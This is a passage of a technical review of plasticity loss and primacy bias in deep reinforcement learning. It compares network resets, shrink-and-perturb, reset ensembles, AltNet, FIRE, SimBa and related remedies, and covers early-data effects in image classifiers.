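| DrQ | 569 | 463 | 492 | 762 |

Both remedies scored below the unmodified agents. The comparison shows that a reset has an effect that these regularisers, at these settings, do not. It doesn't show that overfitting is harmless, because a penalty can also prevent a network from learning what it needs. Li and colleagues got better results by using the validation TD error to select among regularisers during training.

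### Counting updates instead of steps

Under the 2022 schedule, an agent that resets every 200,000 steps makes more updates between resets when its replay ratio is higher, although agents with high replay ratios need resets most. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (2023), D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues tied resets to the number of updates instead. They called their versions of the two agents SR-SAC and SR-SPR, where SR stands for "scaled-by-resetting".

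They reasoned that a network loses some of its ability to learn and generalise with every update. At a high replay ratio, it uses up this ability before the agent has collected enough data, and more frequent resets restore it. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) adopts the same rule. For example, an agent that resets every 400,000 steps at 1 update per step should reset every 200,000 steps at 2 updates per step and every 100,000 at 4.

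Sony's public implementation of SR-SAC (2024) resets all networks and optimisers every 2.56 million updates by default. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) follows the schedule that D'Oro and colleagues suggest and resets every 160,000 steps at 16 updates per step, which is also 2.56 million updates. The table compares this rule with the 2022 schedule for SAC.

| Updates per step | Updates between resets, 2022 schedule | Steps between resets, 2023 schedule |
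|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 2,560,000 |
| 16 | 3,200,000 | 160,000 |
| 32 | 6,400,000 | 80,000 |
| 128 | 25,600,000 | 20,000 |
| 256 | 51,200,000 | 10,000 |

At 1 update per step, an agent on the 2023 schedule would finish a million-step run without a reset, which avoids resets in the setting where they seemed to hurt SAC. SAC's score fell from 651 at 32 updates per step to 520 at 256, perhaps partly because, at the higher rate, each network went through 51.2 million updates before the old schedule reset it.

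D'Oro and colleagues report that resets let them make ten times as many updates as usual and significantly improved performance on both Atari 100k and the Control Suite. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) runs SR-SAC as a baseline with 32 updates per step. In a thread about the work, D'Oro (2023) describes the replay ratio as a way to exchange computing power for data, with more updates where data is expensive and fewer where computing is.

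Training at a high replay ratio takes a lot of computation. According to ICLR Blogposts, D'Oro and colleagues needed 4 days on a V100 graphics processor to run the full Control Suite benchmark at a replay ratio of 32.

Training with periodic resets also has limits. At 100 updates per step, an agent learns mostly from data it already has, but D'Oro reports that it can make only a limited number of updates without collecting new data, and that even a tiny amount of fresh data matters. This fits what Hussing and colleagues found during heavy priming, when the agent had no new data to correct its estimates of untried actions.

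### Shrink-and-perturb

SR-SPR needed a different kind of reset for its early layers. A full reset of these layers had damaged SPR in 2022, but leaving them alone means that they accumulate updates throughout training. D'Oro and colleagues used shrink-and-perturb, which blends the old weights with fresh random ones:

θ_new = λθ_old + μθ_fresh

Both λ and μ are between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 and μ = 0 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 and μ = 1 gives a full reset. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) gives this formula with γ in place of μ.

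Ash and Adams invented the technique to prevent the loss of accuracy in warm-started classifiers, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). Shrinking the weights of a ReLU layer makes its outputs smaller but keeps their relative sizes, so the network retains much of what it has learned. Shrinking also increases the network's errors on familiar examples, so old and new examples influence the next updates more equally. Ash and Adams suggest that this may be why the technique works.

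Every 40,000 updates, SR-SPR fully re-initialises its later layers and moves its convolutional layers, the early ones that process the image, 20% of the way towards random weights. For example, if an old convolutional weight is 2 and the fresh one is 0.5, the result is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. At SPR's usual replay ratio of 2 updates per step, resets happen every 20,000 steps, the same interval as in 2022. At 16 updates per step, the highest ratio at which D'Oro and colleagues ran SR-SPR, they happen every 2,500 steps, or about 40 times in a run.

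### Bigger, Better, Faster

In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) used resets to train a much larger network on the same two hours of Atari play. Their agent, BBF, is based on SR-SPR but uses a 15-layer network with each layer four times the usual width. It makes 8 updates per environment step and so resets every 5,000 steps.

BBF also resets the convolutional layers more strongly, moving them 50% of the way towards random weights, so the weight of 2 in the earlier example would become 1.25. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that larger networks may need stronger resets because they fit their data faster.

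BBF also restarts two other settings at each reset. Over the next 10,000 updates, the number of steps in its return targets, n, falls from 10 to 3, and the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. Targets with a large n help value estimates improve quickly but leave them less accurate eventually, so BBF uses them only while the reset layers are relearning.

The scores below are interquartile means (IQMs) on Atari 100k, where 1 is human performance. EfficientZero is an agent that plans with a learned model of the game.

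| Agent | IQM | Games above human level (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.337 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | 0.631 | 9 |
| EfficientZero | 1.020 | 14 |
| BBF | 1.045 | 12 |

SPR's score is lower here than the 0.380 in the 2022 comparison because Nikishin and colleagues used a different implementation, which performs slightly better.

BBF differs from SR-SPR in too many ways for its score to show the value of resets, but Schwarzer and colleagues also removed its components one at a time. Performance clearly dropped without resets. It also dropped when they went back to moving the convolutional layers only 20% of the way toward new random weights, both on the 26 benchmark games and on 29 others that were not used to design BBF. In 2022, resetting fewer layers had worked better for SPR, so the best reset strength evidently depends on the network and on how many updates it receives.

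Weight decay also helped BBF, more so at higher replay ratios. A closely related penalty lowered the scores of SAC and DrQ in 2022. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because BBF uses weight decay alongside resets rather than in place of them and has a far larger network.

Resets alone did not make larger networks useful. SR-SPR performed best at one to two times its normal width and collapsed at greater widths, while BBF kept improving up to four times normal width. BBF also needed a target network at this size, although earlier Atari agents such as SPR did not use one.

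### Longer runs and other settings

Most of these results come from short runs, and the advantage may not last in longer ones. Schwarzer and colleagues trained SPR, SR-SPR and BBF for a million steps on 55 games, ten times the usual length, at 2 updates per step. SR-SPR's lead over SPR had faded by the end, while BBF stayed ahead of both.

A possible reason is that the reset schedule doesn't depend on buffer size. A new network gets 40,000 updates before its next reset whether the buffer holds 100,000 transitions or a million, so with the larger buffer it trains on each transition a tenth as often. BBF kept its lead with the same number of updates between resets, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation, but BBF may also learn more from each update.

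Resetting an agent's networks too often can limit its performance. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) studies robots that learn without being returned to a starting position at regular intervals (the "embodiment resets" of the title). On Reacher, where an arm must reach a target, re-initialising SAC's actor and critic every 10,000 or 20,000 steps helped at first, but performance then levelled off and the resets kept it from rising further.

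*Reset & Distill* (2024) points out that when an agent learns several tasks in turn, re-initialising its network can make it forget the earlier ones completely. The reset agents of 2022 could recover because the buffer still held the data they needed. If an agent has discarded the data from an old task, a reset erases everything it still retained from that task. The buffer also doesn't help if it never contained useful data, which is probably why resets failed on the dog tasks.

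### What the success of resets proves

A successful reset shows that something was wrong with the old weights, but not what. The 2022 tests rule out unlucky starting weights and stale optimiser averages, but many other causes remain possible.

A fresh network differs from the old one in several ways at once. It has not fitted the early transitions, and its value estimates are small. Its neurons are not dormant, its weights have not grown, and its features have not become too similar to each other. A reset would have worked if any one of these differences mattered, so its success does not show which one did.

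Researchers have changed their explanation of why resets work, though the method has stayed much the same. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues attributed the success of resets to less overfitting to early data. A year later, D'Oro and colleagues, including all five who wrote the 2022 paper, described a general loss of the ability to learn. Schwarzer and colleagues mention both reduced overfitting and a balance between forgetting and plasticity. The scores are compatible with all these explanations.

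Resets may even help an agent that has none of these problems. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that resets may improve exploration, since a re-initialised agent acts differently for a while and can reach states it would otherwise have missed. Outside reinforcement learning, *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering* (2024) found that partial resets improved networks that sort unlabelled data into groups, although tests showed no loss of plasticity. The resets helped the networks leave a mediocre grouping and find a better one.

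The need for repeated resets counts against the narrowest version of the primacy bias, in which only the first few transitions matter. After a reset at step 200,000, the new network's first batches come from a large and varied buffer, yet DrQ still needed further resets on some tasks. Better data could explain part of the gain from these later resets, but some of the damage probably builds up with the number of updates, whatever the network trained on first.

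Remedies aimed at a single cause are more informative than resets. Hussing and colleagues' normalised SAC still benefited from resets at 32 updates per step, so divergence can be only part of what resets repair. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes another targeted remedy, which normalises the weights to keep the effective learning rate stable. With it, an agent called CrossQ improved reliably up to 5 updates per step without resets, though this is far below SR-SAC's 32.

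A more direct test would separate the old network's predictions from its remaining ability to learn. Researchers could train a fresh network to copy the failed agent's outputs on the stored data, then continue training it. The copy would begin with the same policy and value estimates, including their errors, but its weights would have had much less training. If it soon overtook the original, the original had lost its ability to learn. If it also failed to improve, the copied predictions would be the more likely cause, although copying very large value estimates could also make the new network harder to train.

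## Remedies that avoid or soften full resets

The drop in performance after a full reset is only a temporary setback in simulation, but a working robot could fall over or injure someone before its new networks have learned from the replay buffer. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues found that SAC's returns on humanoid-run fell to their starting level after a reset.

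They also tried resets in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a target or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and each unsafe state adds to a running cost. The agent, Worst-Case SAC, learns to predict this cost as well as its reward. A reset erases what it has learned about hazards, so it has to run into them again. Resets raised its returns slightly but sharply increased the costs it accumulated during training.

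### Keeping a trained network in control

Kim and colleagues proposed a reset ensemble of several complete agents, usually two, which start from different random weights and learn from one shared buffer. The agents reset in turn, so at least one trained agent is always available. If each of two agents resets every 400,000 steps, one of them resets every 200,000 steps.

At each step, every agent proposes an action. The critic that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each proposal, and the ensemble chooses proposal k with a probability proportional to

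exp(β × Q(s, a_k) / Q_max)

Q_max is the highest of the estimates, and β sets how strongly the ensemble prefers the action with that estimate. (The paper's formula inverts β, which would contradict its finding that a larger β protects better against collapses.) Suppose β is 50, the usual setting, and the critic's estimates are 100 for the trained agent's action and 90 for the newly reset agent's. The ensemble then chooses the reset agent's action about 0.7% of the time. Once that agent has improved and its action is worth 99, the ensemble chooses it 38% of the time. With β at 300, the collapses on humanoid-run almost disappeared.

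One weakness of this rule is that it relies on the critic with the most updates, which is also the most likely to have diverged or lost plasticity. Kim and colleagues chose that critic because one that has just been reset is bound to be inaccurate.

They tested the ensemble at 1, 2 and 4 updates per step on nine DeepMind Control Suite tasks, Atari 100k and five MiniGrid tasks, which are small mazes with a reward only at the goal. The ensemble had a higher IQM than the plain agent or the agent with ordinary resets, even at low replay ratios. In one maze, FourRooms, only the ensemble learned to reach the goal. Four agents did better than two, but an ensemble without resets did worse than one with them, most of all in FourRooms, so the extra networks explain only part of the gain.

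The ensemble makes resets less disruptive, but they still don't suit every task. In the Atari game Crazy Climber, at 4 updates per step, the agent scored 16,028 without resets, 25,072 with ordinary resets and 56,324 with the ensemble. In Demon Attack, ordinary resets lowered the score from 1,088 to 356, and the ensemble scored 285.

In Safety Gym, Kim and colleagues added the predicted safety cost to the rule for choosing actions. The ensemble earned higher returns than the agent with ordinary resets and incurred a much lower safety cost during training.

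A reset ensemble still lets a newly reset agent act occasionally. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva prevent this in *AltNet*, which uses two networks with separate roles. The active one acts, and both learn from the shared buffer. At each reset, the active network gets new random weights and becomes passive, and its twin takes over. The number of environment steps between resets is

U / (R × N)

U is the number of updates each network makes between its own resets (200,000 in these tests), R is the replay ratio (updates per step), and N is the number of networks. With two networks and a replay ratio of 1, the networks swap every 100,000 steps, so a network makes 100,000 updates before it has to act.

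Maheshwari and colleagues compared the methods on four Control Suite tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each setting. The table shows the return averaged over all of training, including any drops after resets.

| Task | Updates per step | SAC | Ordinary resets | Reset ensemble | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1 | 614 | 527 | 595 | 656 |
| Cheetah | 4 | 534 | 618 | 597 | 719 |
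| Hopper | 1 | 157 | 154 | 188 | 216 |
| Hopper | 4 | 205 | 248 | 277 | 313 |
| Quadruped | 1 | 377 | 568 | 608 | 618 |
| Quadruped | 4 | 241 | 686 | 715 | 702 |
| Walker | 1 | 568 | 615 | 457 | 646 |
| Walker | 4 | 652 | 722 | 721 | 725 |

AltNet has the highest average in seven of the eight rows. Its 95% interval does not overlap with that of ordinary resets in five rows, but it overlaps with that of the reset ensemble in all but the two cheetah rows. The ensemble's average of 457 on walker is also doubtful, because its interval runs from 263 to 646 and another table in the paper lists 643.

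On cheetah at 1 update per step, ordinary resets made SAC perform worse, while AltNet improved its performance. Much of the harm from resets at low replay ratios therefore probably comes from the relearning period, when an untrained network controls the agent.

Maheshwari and colleagues also report that AltNet earned a return of 43.7 after 100,000 steps of hopper-hop, 52 times the best SAC agent's 0.84, on a scale that goes up to 1,000. By 500,000 steps, the ratio had fallen to 1.3.

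Two further tests on quadruped-run help explain what the resets repair. Cutting the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000 lowered returns, as expected if the recovering network depends on old data. Returns also fell when Maheshwari and colleagues stopped the resets after 400,000 steps. By then, both networks had been reset with at least 200,000 transitions in the buffer, so neither had since trained on only a handful of early ones. This damage must have built up during later training.

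AltNet trains two networks at once, which doubles the number of updates. Halving the total number of weights to match plain SAC made little difference, so AltNet's advantage doesn't come from the networks' combined size. The passive network learns only from the other network's actions, so it can't try the actions it overvalues and correct its estimates until it takes control.

### Changing part of the network

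Self-distillation, another way to avoid a collapse, copies the old behaviour into a new network. *AltNet* describes a method by Igl and colleagues that trains a newly initialised network to imitate the agent's current policy, so the agent gets fresh weights and keeps its skill. If the policy is poor, the new network copies its faults too, so the method should work best for an agent that acts well but has lost plasticity.

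Recycling dormant neurons changes much less of the network than a full reset. Sokar and colleagues, who introduced the dormancy score, propose a method called ReDo that regularly finds neurons at or below the threshold, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The recycled neurons have no effect on the output until training changes their outgoing weights. Sokar and colleagues report fewer dormant neurons and better performance. But ReDo only recycles neurons that the score identifies, so it does not reset neurons that are active but overfitted.

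Plasticity injection, which Nikishin and a different group of colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the network's predictions exactly as they were. It freezes the old network and adds two new ones that start with identical random weights:

f(x) = f_old(x) + f_new(x) − f_copy(x)

The last two terms cancel at first, and training then changes only f_new. The agent can therefore learn with fresh weights but starts from its old value estimates, including any that have diverged. If it improves more than an untreated agent, the old predictions can't have been the only obstacle.

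FIRE takes a different approach, which Han, Park and colleagues describe in *FIRE* (2026). A layer's weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. If it stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and another by 0.1, differences along the second direction almost vanish from the layer's output. FIRE keeps the directions and sets every factor to 1. The new matrix is

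W_new = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This is the closest matrix to W that stretches all directions equally, with closeness measured by the sum of squared weight changes. Han and colleagues prove that such matrices limit three symptoms of plasticity loss: low effective rank, dormant neurons and sharp changes in the loss. For example, if the inputs vary equally in every direction, every neuron in the layer has a dormancy score of 1.

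Computing W_new exactly is expensive, so they approximate it. They first divide W by its overall size and then repeat a simple calculation that changes each stretching factor σ to

1.5σ − 0.5σ³

A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 in successive rounds. Han and colleagues use five rounds, which add less than 1% to training time. Very small factors don't reach 1 (0.01 reaches only 0.08), but five rounds were enough for strong results in their image tests.

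### A comparison from the same checkpoint

Han and colleagues compared FIRE with full resets, plasticity injection and shrink-and-perturb, which blends old weights with random ones. They trained each agent at a high replay ratio, stopped halfway and applied each remedy once to the same saved network, with the same replay buffer, so lucky starts and differences in early data couldn't favour any method. The agents collected their own data afterwards, so part of the difference in their final scores may come from better exploration.

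The tests of FIRE covered three Atari games, chosen because DQN loses plasticity badly in them, and three HumanoidBench tasks, in which a simulated humanoid robot must balance, walk or run. FIRE beat the full reset in Asterix and was competitive with it in Beam Rider and Demon Attack. It beat shrink-and-perturb in all three games, though the two were closer on the humanoid tasks. Plasticity injection did poorly in both sets of tests.

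FIRE's success suggests that these agents could improve without losing everything they had learned. If overfitted early knowledge had been the main problem, a method that stays as close as possible to the old weights should have done much worse than a full reset. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a small change in weights can considerably alter a network's predictions, and the comparison covers only six tasks.

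The poor results for plasticity injection are evidence against this, since it preserves the old predictions exactly. In these agents, the predictions may have needed correcting too. Alternatively, training f_new to cancel the frozen network's errors may be harder than training one network to replace them.

Han and colleagues did not test ReDo on reinforcement learning. In image classification with growing datasets, ReDo and two similar methods did poorly overall.

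### Agents designed for many updates

A network that tolerates heavy updating might not need any of these repairs. BRO, the agent from *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, was an early attempt to build one. It gives SAC a larger critic with layer normalisation and weight decay, and explores more optimistically, but it also depends on resets. In *SimBa* (2024), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that without resets, BRO scored below 300 out of 1,000 on a set of dog and humanoid tasks from the Control Suite at every replay ratio they tried.

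BRO resets at 15,000, 50,000, 250,000, 500,000 and 750,000 steps, so two of its five resets fall in the first 5% of a million-step run. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggested this kind of schedule after finding that plasticity fell fastest at the start.

SimBa, the network design that gives Lee and colleagues' paper its title, changes three parts of SAC's actor and critic:

- It rescales each observation using the running mean and variance of everything the agent has observed.
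- It adds shortcuts that carry information past each block of layers unchanged.
- It applies layer normalisation inside each block and again before the output.

No single component accounts for SimBa's gains. On the dog and humanoid tasks, the shortcuts alone raised the average return by 50 points and layer normalisation alone by 150, while the full design raised it by 550. SimBa's advantage was larger on tasks with more inputs, which fits Hussing and colleagues' suggestion that the dog's large observations make value divergence worse.

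Lee and colleagues then trained SimBa with 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates per step. Performance improved with every increase, even without resets, and resets every 500,000 updates improved it further. The design therefore prevents the collapse that heavy updating causes in plain SAC, but some damage remains that resets can repair.

SimbaV2, which Lee, Lee and colleagues present in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removes most of that remaining damage. SimBa's layer normalisation controls the size of the features but not of the weights, which can keep growing and so change the effective learning rate. SimbaV2 rescales the features to length 1 throughout the network, extending the idea that Hussing and colleagues applied before the critic's last layer. It also rescales the weight vectors to length 1 after every update.

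SimbaV2 also changes the critic, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of possible returns instead of a single value. The value estimate is the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest return in the set or grow without limit. SimbaV2 rescales rewards so that returns fit within the set's range.

The 2025 paper tested 1, 2, 4 and 8 updates per step. SimbaV2 kept improving with more updates without needing resets, and adding resets made it slightly worse. A version with the new critic and scaled rewards but without the length-1 normalisation did not benefit from more updates per step. Preventing runaway value estimates was therefore not enough, and the size of the features and weights must also have mattered.

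Like the results for Hussing and colleagues' normalised SAC, this suggests that agents can keep improving without forgetting their early learning. But an agent needs time to recover after each reset, and at 8 updates per step it is reset every 62,500 steps, so these recovery periods could hide a small benefit of forgetting.

SimbaV2's gain from extra updates was also modest. Over 57 tasks, its average normalised score was 0.892 at 2 updates per step and 0.911 at 8, with margins of error of 0.032 and 0.044. Its score at 2 updates per step was already higher than the best results of BRO (0.807) and SimBa (0.818), so a better network improved scores more here than extra updates did.

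CrossQ, a variant of SAC, provides separate evidence about weight growth. It uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread across the training batch. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025), Palenicek, Vogt and Peters added weight normalisation because the original CrossQ's weights grew much faster at 5 updates per step than at 1, and training became unstable. Errors in its value estimates weren't a reliable sign of failure. On dog-stand, for example, CrossQ learned unreliably at 5 updates per step even though those errors varied little.

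Palenicek and colleagues fixed the length of the weights in the critic's first two layers, applied weight decay to the last layer and restored the target network that CrossQ had removed. They tested the modified algorithm on 15 Control Suite tasks and 10 tasks from MyoSuite, where an agent controls simulated muscles. At 5 updates per step, it was competitive with BRO at 10. It used no resets and had about 600,000 weights, compared with BRO's 5 million.

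Removing weight normalisation reduced performance more than any other change Palenicek and colleagues tried, and without it the agent often learned nothing useful on MyoSuite. Removing the target network was nearly as harmful on the Control Suite but made no significant difference on MyoSuite. They didn't add resets to the finished agent or go beyond 5 updates per step, so their results don't show whether weight normalisation prevents all the damage that a reset would repair.

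### How far SimBa scales without resets

Han and colleagues built their humanoid agents with SimBa and wrote that its replay ratio did not scale beyond 1 without resets. This seems to contradict the SimBa paper, which reports improvement up to a replay ratio of 16.

Most of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Han and colleagues cite the SimbaV2 paper, in which SimBa did not improve beyond 1 update per step on five hard HumanoidBench tasks. SimBa's gains up to 16 updates per step were on the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks. Han and colleagues' own humanoid tasks come from HumanoidBench, so their statement is reasonable for that experiment but too broad as a description of SimBa.

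A smaller conflict remains, because Lee and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that without resets SimBa also levels off on the Control Suite tasks, at 2 updates per step. The two papers share several authors, use SAC on the same group of tasks and measure average return, which the later one divides by 1,000. In the later paper's main comparison, SimBa averaged 0.706 on these tasks at low replay ratios and 0.720 at high ones, with margins of error of 0.05 and 0.087, so any improvement was too small to measure reliably. Together, the papers suggest that heavy updating doesn't make SimBa collapse on these tasks, but the benefit of going beyond 2 updates per step is uncertain. Both papers found that resets helped SimBa at high replay ratios.

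### Remedies aimed at the primacy bias by name

SimbaV2 and CrossQ with weight normalisation were designed mainly for stable training. Kang and colleagues designed Forget and Grow, which combines resets, recency-weighted sampling and a growing critic, to address the primacy bias directly. They argue that resetting more often can make the bias worse, because it lets agents use higher replay ratios and so draw old transitions more times. Here, as in their other argument about draw counts, they overlook that a network hasn't trained on the draws made before its reset.

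Kang and colleagues mapped the critic's error across the buffer and found that a version of SAC with an expanding network fitted recent transitions better than one with resets alone. Its loss also rose little or not at all over time. They acknowledge that the experiment was small. New layers also add untrained weights and extra capacity, so they could help a network fit recent data whether or not early data had caused the problem. Sample Weight Decay also favours recent transitions but changes only the sampling, so it gives a cleaner test of the role of early data.

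*Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) also targets the primacy bias directly. It tracks the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to changes in its weights, and uses distinct phases in how the matrix evolves to guide what the network forgets.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Failure it targets | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
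| Reset ensemble | Agents reset in turn, and trained ones usually act | Collapse after a reset | Higher IQM than ordinary resets on three benchmarks |
| AltNet | Only a trained network acts | Collapse after a reset | Clearly better than ordinary resets in 5 of 8 settings |
| Self-distillation | A fresh network copies the old policy | Loss of plasticity | No direct comparison with the other remedies here |
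| Dormant-neuron recycling | Inactive neurons get new weights | Dormancy | Gains reported by its designers, but poor results in later image tests |
| Plasticity injection | A new trainable network joins the frozen old one | Loss of plasticity | Poor results from the same checkpoint as FIRE |
| FIRE | Each layer stretches all directions equally | Loss of plasticity | As good as or better than a full reset from the same checkpoint |
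| BRO | Larger, regularised critic, plus resets | Instability in large networks | Strong with resets, but fails without them |
| SimBa | Normalised inputs and features, with shortcuts | Overfitting in large networks | No collapse at up to 16 updates per step, but resets still help |
| SimbaV2 | Features and weights of fixed length, bounded value estimates | Growth of features and weights | Improves up to 8 updates per step, and resets slightly hurt |
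| CrossQ with weight normalisation | Weights of fixed length | Falling effective learning rate | Matches BRO with half the updates and no resets |
| Forget and Grow | Less sampling of old data, new critic layers and resets | Primacy bias | Lower loss on recent data in a small experiment |

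## Early-data effects in learners without a standard replay buffer

An agent with a standard replay buffer trains on its early transitions more often than on later ones, and its value estimates can diverge if it uses TD learning. These mechanisms don't explain all the lasting effects of early data, because two older studies found such effects in ordinary image classifiers, which have neither a replay buffer nor value estimates. Both studies came out before anyone used the term "primacy bias" for neural networks. Later research found related effects in agents that discard their data, agents that learn a model of their environment, and language models.

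### Warm-started classifiers

A company that receives new data every day would save time by continuing to train yesterday's network instead of starting again. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams simulated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained on a random half of the training images until it stopped improving, then on all of them. Another started from random weights and trained on all the images from the beginning.

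Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one usually classified new images less accurately. The table shows accuracy on held-out images with the Adam optimiser. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Classifier | Images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer network | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
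| 18-layer network | SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| 3-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| 3-layer network | SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Accuracy is low throughout because Ash and Adams left out standard aids such as training on altered copies of the images.

Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost almost nothing. Its loss function has no separate local minima where training could get stuck, so the starting point matters little. A deep network can fit the same training images in many ways, and Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the simplest of them.

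The first half of the data was a random sample of the whole, so it wasn't misleading. The warm-started network also trained more in total, so too little training doesn't explain why it did worse. Even a few passes through the half-sized dataset were enough to hurt its performance.

Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had caught up by largely forgetting the first round of training. Consistent with this, Lyle and colleagues later found that raising the learning rate partway through training can close the gap.

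However, when Ash and Adams trained a network on one dataset and then on a small part of another, the earlier training often helped. As the second dataset grew, a newly initialized network often overtook the pretrained one. Similarly, what an agent learns from its first transitions becomes less useful as it collects better data.

### Critical periods

Warm-starting changes how much data a network sees first, whereas Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, changed the quality of that early data. They took the idea from biology, where covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently impair vision in that eye.

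In one experiment, networks trained on blurred CIFAR-10 images, which had been shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged again. The number of epochs (passes through the data) on blurred images varied, but every network then trained for another 160 epochs on sharp ones. Networks that had spent more than about 40 to 60 epochs on blurred images never caught up with a network trained only on sharp images, and their final error was up to three times as high.

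The learning rate is a possible confounder. It fell by 3% per epoch, so after 60 epochs it was only 16% of its starting value, and a network that switched late corrected its weights in smaller steps. But a similar pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, although the critical period lasted longer.

Achille and colleagues also fixed the blurred phase at 40 epochs and varied when it began. It did the most damage when it started around epoch 30, and little or none when it started much later. The amount of bad data was the same each time, so the difference came from timing. Most reinforcement learning experiments on primacy bias don't isolate timing this well.

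The kind of early data also mattered. Networks recovered fully from initial training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues think this is because noise contains no information about real images, whereas blurred images train the network to ignore fine detail.

A long blurred phase shifted the work of classification from the middle layers, which normally handle medium-sized details, to the later ones. The network could shift some of this work back if the blur ended early, but the division of work hardly changed if it ended late. Dormant neurons are probably not essential to such effects, since *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks without the ReLU units that can get stuck at zero.

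### When a classifier's data changes during training

A reinforcement learning agent's data changes even in a fixed environment, because its behaviour and value estimates keep changing. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) first imitated this with a classifier, where they could control every change. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs and altered the data only during the first 1,000. In one version, the dataset started small and grew. In the other two, every label was wrong at first and the researchers gradually corrected them. Until then, the wrong labels either stayed the same or changed at random every epoch.

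| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Randomly changing wrong labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The networks then trained for 1,500 epochs on the full, correct dataset. All of them fitted it almost perfectly, but their test errors levelled off at different values, so training error alone would not have shown the damage. The growing dataset, which most resembles a replay buffer as it fills, did the most harm.

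Igl and colleagues explain this with their legacy feature hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are good enough for the new data, even when better ones exist. The hypothesis predicts that useless early features do little harm, because the network would not keep them.

They tested the prediction by training networks for 700 epochs on altered data, then 800 on the full dataset. To measure how useful the network's features were after the first phase, they froze them and trained only a new last layer on the correct data. Networks whose features supported an accuracy of only about 30% ended up almost as good as one trained with no altered data, while those whose features supported about 60% ended up markedly worse. This may also be why blur harmed Achille and colleagues' networks more than noise did.

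A general loss of plasticity does not easily explain the result. If the first phase had left networks less able to learn, for example by killing neurons, those with nearly useless features should have done worse too. The result fits better with the idea that a network in the lazy regime keeps relying on old features. But the data in this test changed only once, while an agent's targets change throughout training, so loss of plasticity could still matter more in reinforcement learning.

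Igl and colleagues also trained fresh networks to copy the damaged networks' answers on the training images, without giving them the true labels. The copies made about as few errors on new images as a network trained on unaltered data from the start. This showed that the damaged networks' answers on the training images were still good, and that the fault was in how those networks had arrived at them.

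### Distilling an agent into a fresh network

Igl and colleagues used this finding to design Iterated Relearning (ITER), a form of self-distillation for agents that don't store old data. They combined it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience, makes a few passes through it and then discards it. Each transition gets the same number of passes, so early transitions get no extra training. A full reset would be disastrous for such an agent, since it would lose its skill and have no buffer to relearn from. In ITER, the old network takes over the role of the buffer:

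1. Train the agent with PPO as usual.
2. Create a new network with random weights, called the student.
3. Train the student to match the policy and value estimates of the current network, called the teacher.
4. Replace the teacher with the student, and repeat.

In practice, the teacher keeps learning during step 3, and both networks train on the same new batches, so ITER needs no extra experience. The student's loss is roughly

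α₁ × (difference from the teacher's policy) + α₂ × (difference from the teacher's value estimates) + PPO loss

Both α₁ and α₂ fall to zero during the step, so the student moves from copying the teacher to earning reward. The method worked less well without the PPO term.

Igl and colleagues tested ITER in Multiroom, where an agent has to cross up to four connected rooms in a new layout each time. ITER did better than plain PPO, most clearly in layouts with more rooms. It also learned much faster in Boxoban, a puzzle about moving boxes onto targets.

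Neither of these tests had separate layouts for training and testing, so the best evidence on generalisation comes from ProcGen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were tested on levels they had never seen. ITER raised PPO's average score on the new levels across six games, even though all the agents already used weight decay. In Climber, it did so without raising the score on the training levels, the same pattern as in the classifier experiment. A low score on new levels doesn't show whether an agent is less skilled there or is pursuing a different goal.

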